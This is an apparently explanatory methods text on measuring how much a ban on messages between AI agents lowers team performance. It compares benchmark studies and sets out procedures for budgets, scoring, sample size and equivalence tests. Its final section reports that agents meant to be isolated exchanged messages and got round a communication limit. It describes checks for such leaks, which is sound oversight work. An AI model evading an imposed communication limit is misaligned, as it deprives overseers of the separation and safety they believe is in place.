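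On long tasks, agents use most of their tokens rereading their own history. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. An agent that takes 30 steps rereads 0 + 1,000 + … + 29,000 = 435,000 tokens. Three agents that take 10 steps each reread 45,000 tokens per agent, or 135,000 in total. A team that divides a long task cleanly can therefore read much less than a single agent, even if its members exchange some messages, although a team that debates a short question reads more. The saving shrinks if agents repeat one another's steps.

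### Five architectures on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. They released the results in December 2025 and revised them in 2026. The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs.
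- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds and then vote.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks the results.
- **Hybrid:** a centralized team whose members can also message one another directly.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each system completed, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
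|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 27.8 |

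The independent scores in the first three rows come from rounded percentage changes, so they could be off by a few tenths of a point. The two coding benchmarks used only 20 tasks per model.

Every team beat the single agent on financial analysis. The single agent worked through the news and company filings one after another, and its analysis was too narrow. In a centralized team, one agent studied the news, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations.

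Every team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

### Missing messages or a weak silent team

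The independent and decentralized teams both have three agents and no orchestrator, so the gap between their scores looks like the effect of messages. The decentralized team scored 16.2 points higher on PlanCraft and 14.0 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus. On BrowseComp-Plus, it did 9% better than the single agent, while the independent team did 35% worse than the single agent. If these gaps measured the value of messages, banning messages would lower scores substantially.

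But the teams also differed in how they produced a final answer. The independent team's outputs were joined with no vote or comparison. This may work for a financial report, where three partial analyses can add up to a fuller one, but it works badly when a task needs one answer or one sequence of actions, because the joined output can contradict itself.

The teams used different amounts of compute too. Kim and colleagues report an overhead of 58% for the independent team and 263% for the decentralized one, relative to the single agent. They call these token budgets, but the percentages match the increases in average turns, from 7.2 for the single agent to 11.4 for the independent team and 26.1 for the decentralized team. The decentralized team took 2.3 times as many turns as the independent one, and the paper's figures for success per 1,000 tokens imply the same ratio in tokens. The configured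 step limits also differed, at 10 for the single agent and 27 for the decentralized team (three agents, three rounds and three steps per round).

PlanCraft shows most clearly that the silent team was weak for reasons other than missing messages. A single agent exchanges no messages either, and it completed 56.8% of the tasks. If each independent agent had worked as the single agent did, returning one agent's result at random would also have scored about 56.8%. The silent team's drop to 17.0% must therefore have another cause, such as too few steps per agent or the way the system joined their outputs.

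Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams. This factor estimates, from tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers are wrong. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

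#### Comparing the best systems

Estimates of the capability tax should count the single agent as one of the silent designs if the purpose of the ban allows it. Including the single agent changes the estimates a lot.

| Benchmark | Decentralized minus independent | Best team with messages minus best silent system |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | +6.1 | +8.3 |
| Workbench | +10.4 | +3.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | +14.0 | +2.9 |
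| PlanCraft | +16.2 | −22.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | +5.0 | −1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | −2.8 | −2.8 |

Where the last column is negative, the estimated tax is zero. Messages seem most valuable on financial analysis, which is easy to split among agents, and the large gap on PlanCraft disappears. These estimates are rough because the communicating teams used more compute, which probably inflates the positive values, and because the researchers did not tune any system separately for each benchmark.

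The silent team's weakness also varies with the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues tested three newer models that they had not used to fit their statistical model. With GPT-5.2, the silent team scored 35%, below the single agent's 45%. It beat the single agent by 4 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 2 points with Gemini 3 Flash. The decentralized team beat the silent team by 13 points with GPT-5.2, 10 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4 with Gemini 3 Flash.

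### A repaired independent team

For a fair comparison, the independent team would need the same total token budget as the communicating team and enough steps for each agent to finish. The budget would usually allow enough steps, since three complete single-agent runs take about 21.6 turns on average, fewer than the decentralized team's 26.1.

Each agent should work in its own copy of the environment, so that one agent's actions don't disrupt another's. The system then submits one result, chosen by a check that suits the task, such as a vote for short answers, tests for code, or a judge for a report. On PlanCraft, a program can check whether an agent made the item. If three attempts each succeeded 56.8% of the time and failed independently, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. Real failures overlap, so the actual figure would be lower, but it would not fall below 56.8%. The communicating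 team should get the same final check, or the comparison would favour the team that doesn't communicate.

Some environments can't be copied or reset. For example, an airline can't book three real flights and keep the best one. Each agent can instead draft a plan without carrying it out, and the system can choose one for a single agent to follow.

When a task is too large for one agent, having each agent attempt the whole task separately may still be a poor way to work without communication. A planner could instead divide the work at the start, let the agents work without contact, and merge their findings at the end. This design needs a few one-way messages, so a complete ban on communication would rule it out. Where the limit allows those messages, comparing this design with a team that keeps communicating shows how much messages during the work help.

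A 2026 experiment by Anthropic shows how easily the two arms can differ in more than communication. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter made the final decisions. The agents kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate over a long run. However, the independent agents used for comparison were limited to certain locations in the code. A matched silent arm would let the independent agents search all of the code, with the same total budget and arbiter as the forum agents.

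### A team that serves customers

Yang and Shi enforced their token limit during each run and compared a single agent only with a centralized team. They used τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations about airlines, retail and telecoms. An agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records, and a language model plays the customer. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools and can change settings on a device. The score depends mainly on the final state of the database or device.

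As described earlier, the team's planner, database agent and policy advisor shared one token budget. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and domain | One agent | Team | Team conversations that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini, telecom | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% |
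| Gemini 3 Flash, airline | 80.7% | 55.3% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% |

The team scored 28 points lower on average across the 12 combinations of model and domain in the main analysis (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). It lost in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the study's mechanical checks and tied in the other. Conversations that ran out of budget account for about three quarters of the average gap.

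Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three combinations of model and task where the single agent had scored below 45%, and the team did not outscore the single agent in any of them. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom tasks, the team matched the single agent's score but used 5.5 times as many tokens at the median. With GPT-5-nano, it tied on airline tasks and lost by 10 points on telecom, using about 2.7 times as many tokens.

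#### A planner that could not see the tools

A fault in the team makes these results hard to generalise. Only the database agent received the tool schemas, which list each tool's name and the inputs it accepts, so the planner had to order database changes without seeing the schemas. It named tools that didn't exist in 13% of its orders and used the wrong input names in 19%. The database agent could correct these errors, but it refused or diverted another 41% of the orders. Only 25% went through exactly as written, far below the 90% that Yang and Shi had required in advance.

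Showing the planner the schemas raised this share to 72% in a trial of only 18 orders. Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix, and they report the failure as a departure from their plan. The 28-point loss therefore applies to this team, and a better-built one might lose much less.

Another experiment tested whether the extra planning caused the loss. One agent planned and reviewed every action in a single context, under the same limit as the team. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom tasks, it scored 36.0% while the team scored 12.0% with similar token use. With GPT-5-nano, it beat the team by 8 points on telecom and tied on airline tasks. Planning and review therefore don't fully explain the loss on telecom. The cause was either the division of work or the missing schemas, which the single agent could see.

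### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to use a team, which is that more agents tend to help when a single agent scores below about 45% and to hurt when it scores above that. The threshold comes from a regression on all 260 combinations. The coefficient is 0.040 for the number of agents and −0.236 for its interaction with the single-agent score. The two effects cancel when the single-agent score is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which they convert to about 45%.

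The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it looks. The coefficient of 0.040 can't be distinguished from zero, so the threshold's exact location is very uncertain. The interaction, which makes the benefit of a team shrink as the single agent improves, is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The single-agent score on its own remains significant, but its coefficient is positive, which mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

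In 15 of 16 combinations on the two coding benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat a single agent. Five of those 15 predictions depended on a difference of one task out of 20. The independent team was the best team in four of the nine combinations below 45%, so the rule is about whether adding agents helps, not whether messages help. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

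In the customer-service experiment, the rule was right in 10 of the 12 combinations where the single agent scored clearly above or below 45%. In all ten, the single agent scored above 45%, and always choosing one agent would also have been right. In the two combinations below 45%, the rule predicted that the team would do better, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. The team's only clear gain was 10 points, with GPT-5-nano on airline tasks, when Yang and Shi used a different model to play the customer. The single agent's score there was close to 45%.

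#### Regressing a gain on its own baseline

A simple way to test the rule is to plot the team's gain against the single agent's score and see whether the line slopes down. Yang and Shi prove that the line tends to slope down even when a team's benefit is unrelated to the single agent's ability.

Suppose a single agent and a team both solve 50% of tasks in the long run, whichever model they use. If the single agent is unlucky in one small test and scores 40%, the team's expected score is still 50%, so the team appears to gain 10 points. If the single agent is lucky in another test and scores 60%, the team appears to lose 10. A plot of the team's gain against the single agent's score would make teams appear to help weak agents and hurt strong ones, with a threshold at 50%, even though the two systems are equally good.

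The error arises because the gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so the same luck affects both axes. Let β be the true slope, and let λ be the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences in ability. If the sampling errors of the two systems are independent, the measured slope approaches

λβ − (1 − λ).

With no true relationship (β = 0) and λ = 0.75, the measured slope is −0.25. Measuring ability on separate tasks removes the second term. The slope then approaches λ′β, where λ′ is the equivalent share for the separate tasks. This can make a real slope look smaller, but it can't produce a slope when β = 0.

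Yang and Shi therefore measured each model's ability by its single-agent scores in the other two domains. The slope was −0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so the team's disadvantage might grow with ability, stay constant or shrink. The same problem probably made the rule look more accurate in its original validation. Yang and Shi simulated a validation with 16 combinations and 20 tasks for each, and the rule was right 60% of the time on average even when ability had no effect on the gain.

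### Why a losing team may still need its messages

A single agent often beats a team. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. These experiments compare one agent with a team whose members can talk, so they don't show that messages are useless or that limiting them does no harm. Measuring the effect of a limit requires comparing the team with the same team sending fewer messages.

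The customer-service team shows the difference, because it already does worse than one agent and would do far worse without messages. Its planner couldn't use the database and its database agent couldn't talk to the customer, so without messages between them the team could not look up or change a booking at the customer's request. It might still pass some of the 24 airline tasks, out of 50, in which the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, but it would fail nearly all the rest.

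A designer who can switch to a single agent avoids this loss, and the experiment suggests that switching would improve performance. But the designer may have separated the roles for safety, so that no agent both reads customers' messages and controls the database. The relevant loss is then the difference in performance between the best separated team that can talk freely and the best one that obeys the limit. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yang and Shi measured this difference.

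### Time as a separate cost

A team that scores no higher than one agent may still finish sooner. Kim and colleagues' decentralized team could take up to 27 steps, but its three agents worked in parallel, so at most nine steps had to run in sequence. The single agent could take ten steps in sequence. The team could therefore use far more tokens without taking much longer, apart from the time its agents spent waiting for one another.

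Anthropic built its research system around this advantage. A lead agent divides a query among subagents that search in parallel. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that running three to five subagents at once, each using three or more tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. Splitting the work equally among five subagents could cut the time by at most 80%, so part of the 90% reduction must come from the parallel tool calls, which a single agent could also make.

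The 90% figure comes from comparing subagents that run in parallel with subagents that run one after another, so it shows the value of parallel work, not of messages between agents. Subagents can run in parallel even if they search separately and report only to the lead agent.

Anthropic also reported better results, but without equalizing compute. According to a summary by ZenML, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The gain may therefore come largely from more searching and reading. Anthropic warns that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research tasks do.

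Other teams may be slower than one agent. In the customer-service experiment, the planner had to wait for the database agent before answering the customer, and every turn that used a tool took at least two model calls instead of one. Dividing the roles added steps and let little work happen in parallel.

Messages between agents can shorten or lengthen a task. In a hypothetical example, one agent needs 60 minutes for a report, with 10 to plan, 40 to read sources and 10 to write. Four agents that divide the reading evenly finish in 30 minutes, or 36 if they pause twice for three minutes to exchange findings. Without messages, they might read some of the same sources, so that the reading takes 14 minutes instead of 10 and the report takes 34. Banning messages would then save two minutes. If the duplicated reading added ten minutes instead of four, the report would take 40 minutes without messages,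 four more than with them.

Researchers can express how much a communication limit hurts a team as the extra time the team needs to reach the same score as a team without the limit, given the same token budget. This requires running both teams with the same number of agents working in parallel and recording when each agent starts, waits and finishes.

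## Checks that keep the comparison valid

Banning messages seems to lower scores by zero to about three points on short questions that every agent can see. A fault in the test software can create or hide a gap of that size, and so can chance when a test has only 100 questions. A researcher therefore has to plan the comparison before running it and check the logs before trusting the scores.

### A procedure

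1. Write down the limit: which agents may read which others, how often and how much, and whether the rule covers shared files and the aggregator.
2. Choose the resource to hold equal, several budgets that include the one planned for deployment, and the largest tax that would be acceptable.
3. Set up four arms: an unrestricted team, a team under the limit, a silent team, and a single agent with the whole budget. The silent arm shows whether the permitted messages help at all.
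4. Tune every arm at every budget on a separate set of questions, and try the same number of designs for each.
5. Run all arms on the same new questions, and log every prompt, answer, token count and error.
6. Read the logs before the scores, and repeat any run that failed for a technical reason.
7. At each budget, report the difference between arms on the same questions, with a confidence interval.

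The researcher should use the tuning questions to pick the best arm overall and the best arm that obeys the communication limit. The gap between their scores on the new questions is an estimate of how much the limit lowers performance.

Yang and Shi published their plan before their experiment and dated each later change to it. They judged from logs alone whether each team had run properly. For example, at most 5% of calls could hit the length cap. Three combinations with Qwen3.5-9B failed such checks, so Yang and Shi excluded them from the main analysis. Reading the logs first matters because people look harder for faults when a score surprises them, so they tend to correct errors in only one direction.

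Tuning the communicating system more than the silent one can make silence appear to lower scores when it doesn't. Suppose that all designs of both systems are equally good, and that chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of twelve communicating designs will score about 1.6 points above the true average, and the best of three silent designs about 0.8 points above it. Comparing those scores would show a loss of 0.8 points from silence where none exists. Testing the chosen designs on new questions removes this error, but it doesn't help if the silent system is worse because it was poorly tuned.

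The best design can also change with the budget. Tran and Kiela tried a prompt that told the single agent to compare interpretations of a question before answering. The prompt raised average accuracy by 4.7 points at 100 thinking tokens and lowered it by 2.4 points at 500.

### Several budgets

A comparison at one budget can be misleading about the effect of a communication limit at another. Tran and Kiela tested six budgets. These are their average scores over four models and two question sets.

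| Requested thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Judged ensemble | Debate minus ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% | 9.0 |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 0.0 |

If the limit rules out giving a single agent the whole budget, the judged ensemble is the only silent design here, and the estimated tax falls from 9 points to zero as the budget grows. If a single agent is allowed, the estimated tax is 8 points at the smallest budget and zero at every larger one. The figures at 100 tokens are the least reliable because Gemini's interface gave the teams extra thinking.

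The same curve gives a rough estimate of how much more budget the ensemble needs to match debate. Debate scored 40.3% with 2,000 requested tokens, and the ensemble passed that score with 5,000, so the ensemble needed at most 2.5 times debate's budget.

### Empty, cut-off and crashed runs

When a debate's text nearly fills the model server's context window, an agent may return an empty answer. The scoring program marks the empty answer wrong, so debate seems to have failed.

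This happened to Ferreira and colleagues when they first ran five models that write long reasoning, using context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, at least 93% of the final answers were empty on three of the tasks. Across all models, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points. After they reran the affected debates with context windows of 131,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

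Context window overflow handicaps the arm with the most messages, so it makes a communication limit look less harmful than it is. Ferreira and colleagues advise a window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the token allowance for each answer. If the deployed system will have a small window, the accuracy loss would also occur in deployment, but the unrestricted arm should then use fewer agents or shorter messages, as a sensible designer would.

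A cap on answer length can bias the comparison the other way. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate at first led voting by 3.2 points. The software should have allowed reasoning models 40,960 thinking tokens, but it didn't recognise the names of eight models and limited them to 4,096. This cut off many independent answers mid-derivation. The limit affected debate less, because models in later rounds could build on a peer's answer and finish sooner. With the full allowance, debate trailed voting by 0.6 points (95% confidence interval from 2.2 behind to 1.0 ahead).

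In the corrected runs, debate also generated fewer tokens than the vote, at the median about 0.6 times as many. The two systems had made the same number of calls, so a researcher who wanted equal generated tokens would have had to match them again. Tokens are worth recounting after every repair.

#### Crashes and repeated seeds

The rule for scoring crashed runs can determine which system wins. In a side analysis by Yang and Shi, 69 of 144 single-agent conversations on airline tasks ended in an error. The multi-agent team led by 16.3 points when they scored these conversations as failures, but trailed by 7.0 when they excluded them. Yang and Shi drew no conclusion from this comparison, which also paired runs from different software.

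A reasonable rule is to repeat a run if the server failed and to count the run as a failure if the system's own design caused the crash. Leaving crashed runs out is riskier, because crashes may be more common on long or difficult tasks.

Repeated runs can also share a fault. Yang and Shi ran three trials with software that sent a locally run model a fixed random seed for each trial. In one set of 50 telecom tasks, the agent team ran out of budget 26 times in the first trial, 27 in the second and 41 in the third. On retail tasks with a later build of the model, the counts were 19, 12 and 43. Yang and Shi replayed opening prompts from six of the retail failures. Five of the six hit the length cap on the first attempt with the third trial's seed, and none did without a fixed seed. The extra failures in the third trial therefore came largely from one unlucky seed.

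### Reading the answers correctly

Debaters often quote one another before giving their own answers. If an agent writes that its peer chose B but that the correct option is C, a program that takes the first option it finds will record B. Agents that never see a peer's answer have none to quote, so this error mostly affects the communicating arm.

If the scoring program mistakes an answer the agent rejects for the agent's own, the score can move either way. The agent can lose credit for rightly rejecting a peer's answer or gain credit for wrongly rejecting a correct one. Ferreira and colleagues took the last answer stated instead, which works better but would still misread "the answer is C, not B". A separate final line in a fixed format is safer, as long as the researcher reports how many answers in each arm the program couldn't read.

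Judges need similar care. Tran and Kiela's judge checked whether the response contained the correct answer, so a response that listed several candidates could receive credit without choosing one. However, the models were prompted to give only a final answer.

Systems sometimes mention the correct answer in their reasoning but submit a wrong one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that a team working in steps missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. The team had mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning on 23 of the 124, and the single agent on 9 of the 72. If both had submitted those answers, the single agent's lead would have shrunk from 52 questions to 38. The scores should count these errors because the systems made them, but a better final step might remove part of the gap.

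### Questions with room for a difference

If both systems answer every question correctly, a test can't show whether communication limits reduce accuracy. On the arithmetic problems that Ferreira and colleagues used, 17 of the 23 models scored 100% both in debate and in the vote, so the average gap across all models was bound to be small.

Easy questions shrink the measured effect of a communication limit, even when they make up only part of a benchmark. If both systems always solve three quarters of the questions and the limit lowers accuracy by 4 points on the rest, the overall gap is 1 point. Questions that neither system can solve shrink the gap in the same way.

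A pilot on separate questions can show which sources have room for improvement. Running the final test and then keeping only the questions that the silent arm missed would bias the comparison. Some of those misses would be bad luck, so the unrestricted arm would do better on the questions kept even if the two systems were equally good.

Models may also remember benchmark questions from training, so messages between agents can add less. Rewording the questions is a partial check. When Tran and Kiela had a model completely rephrase MuSiQue questions, the accuracy of a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. That change is as large as many of the accuracy losses from limited communication that a researcher might want to measure. But Ferreira and colleagues found that average scores on a version of the school maths problems with altered wording and numbers stayed within a point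 of those on the originals.

### How many questions

Let a be the share of questions that only the unrestricted system gets right, and b the share that only the limited system gets right. The measured gap is d = a − b, and the systems disagree on a share s = a + b. Over n questions, the standard error of the gap is

√[(s − d²) / n],

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Questions on which both systems are right, or both wrong, add nothing to the gap, which is why comparing systems on the same questions is so much more precise.

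Tran and Kiela's counts for Qwen3-30B show the benefit of pairing results by question. Of 1,175 questions, 96 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 60 only by the team that worked in steps, a gap of 3.1 percentage points. The paired interval runs from 1.0 to 5.1 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different questions would widen the interval to −0.4 to 6.5, which includes zero, so the analysis would miss the difference.

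To find the number of questions needed, a researcher has to choose how often the test should detect a real gap. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call 80% power, the number is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s − d²) / d².

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula that also allows for several answers to each question.

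| Disagreement between systems | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 430 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 2,600 |

The middle row is realistic for some comparisons. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the single agent and the team disagreed on 13.3% of questions with Qwen3-30B and 16.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 15% disagreement, a test of 100 questions has an interval of about 7.6 points either way, and the true gap must be nearly 11 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A tie on 100 questions therefore can't show that a communication limit doesn't hurt performance.

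#### Repeated runs

Some of the disagreement between two systems comes from randomness in their answers. If two copies of one system each have a 90% chance of being right on every question, they will disagree on 18% of the questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions, and shows that paired comparisons that average over repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller.

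With that 18% disagreement, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,500 questions if each system answers once. Averaging each system's score over four answers per question reduces that to about 880 questions. The total number of runs is the same, so repetition helps when good questions are scarce but doesn't save compute. Repetition also can't remove the uncertainty that comes from a communication limit hurting on some questions and helping on others, if that happens.

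Four runs on one question don't count as four separate questions. To get an interval for the gap, a researcher can repeatedly draw questions at random from the test, keeping each question's runs together, and see how much the gap varies. Yang and Shi did this with 50 tasks and three runs of each. For GPT-5-nano on airline tasks, the team led by 2.7 points, but the interval ran from 6.7 points behind to 12.7 ahead, which is too wide to establish a tie.

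Published confidence intervals may well be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would therefore be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Testing on more questions also doesn't show whether a result holds for other models. Yang and Shi simulated their experiment beforehand to check that it was large enough, but the simulation included only variation among tasks. Across models and domains, the variance of the real results around the fitted line was 18.6 times what variation among tasks predicted. A tax estimated precisely for one model on one benchmark may therefore be quite different for another model or benchmark.

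### Showing that a tax is small enough

A result that isn't significantly different from zero doesn't show that the tax is zero. The test may simply have been too small. Equivalence testing asks instead whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Before seeing any results, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable tax, called the margin. The limit passes if the whole confidence interval for the tax lies below it. (A full equivalence test also sets a bound on the other side. A designer who only worries about lost performance needs just the upper one, and statisticians call that version a non-inferiority test.)

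In these invented results, the margin is 2 points and the systems disagree on 15% of questions.

| Questions | Measured gap | 95% interval | Clearly above zero? | Below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −7.6 to 7.6 | no | no |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −1.9 to 2.9 | no | no |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | yes | yes |

The first two tests leave the question open. The last finds a real tax that the designer had already decided to accept.

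With a 2-point margin, a test needs about 2,900 questions to have an 80% chance of passing if the true tax is zero. If the true tax is 1 point, the test needs about 11,800, because the tax is then only 1 point below the margin. A designer should therefore base the margin on how large a tax the safety benefit justifies, and then check whether a large enough test is feasible. Choosing the margin after seeing the results would allow almost any result to pass, because the designer could set it just above the upper end of the interval.

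*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent here is to run the unrestricted team twice and compare the scores. If the interval for the difference is far from zero, something other than the communication limit is affecting the results. The opposite check uses a task known to require messages, where the procedure should find that the limit lowers the score substantially.

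### Whether the limit held

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages. A rule in a prompt or a diagram is therefore not enough evidence that agents in a no-communication arm exchanged no messages.

Leaked messages usually make the performance loss from a communication limit look too small. Suppose a ban on messages would lower accuracy by 8 points if fully enforced, but in a quarter of the runs agents still exchange messages and get their full benefit. The measured loss is then only 6 points. A designer might adopt the ban because the loss seemed small, then lose more accuracy once the ban was properly enforced. Until then, the ban would also provide less safety than the designer believed.

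Forbidden messages can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Agents that spend part of their compute budget on these messages have less left for the task. If the messages don't help, the supposedly silent arm scores lower than a truly silent one would, and the comparison overstates how much the communication limit hurts performance.

One check for unintended communication is to put a different random string in each agent's context and search the other agents' prompts and outputs for it. This finds copied text but not coded messages. The odd-or-even problem can reveal both. Each of two agents holds one random bit and must say whether the sum of the two bits is odd or even. An agent without the other's bit is right only 50% of the time. In 400 trials, chance alone would rarely take an agent above 55%, and a score of 60% would suggest that the missing bit got through in about a fifth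 of the trials. The researcher should score each agent's answers separately, because a vote can itself carry information. Agents that pass this test may still communicate on a longer task with tools, so the researcher should also check the logs of the main experiment.

If agents got around the communication limit, the best remedy is to close the channel they used and rerun the whole arm. Discarding only the runs with leaks could introduce a new bias, since agents may be more likely to seek help on difficult tasks. If a rerun is impossible, the researcher should keep all the runs, report the share with leaks, and describe the result as the effect of the limit as it was actually enforced.
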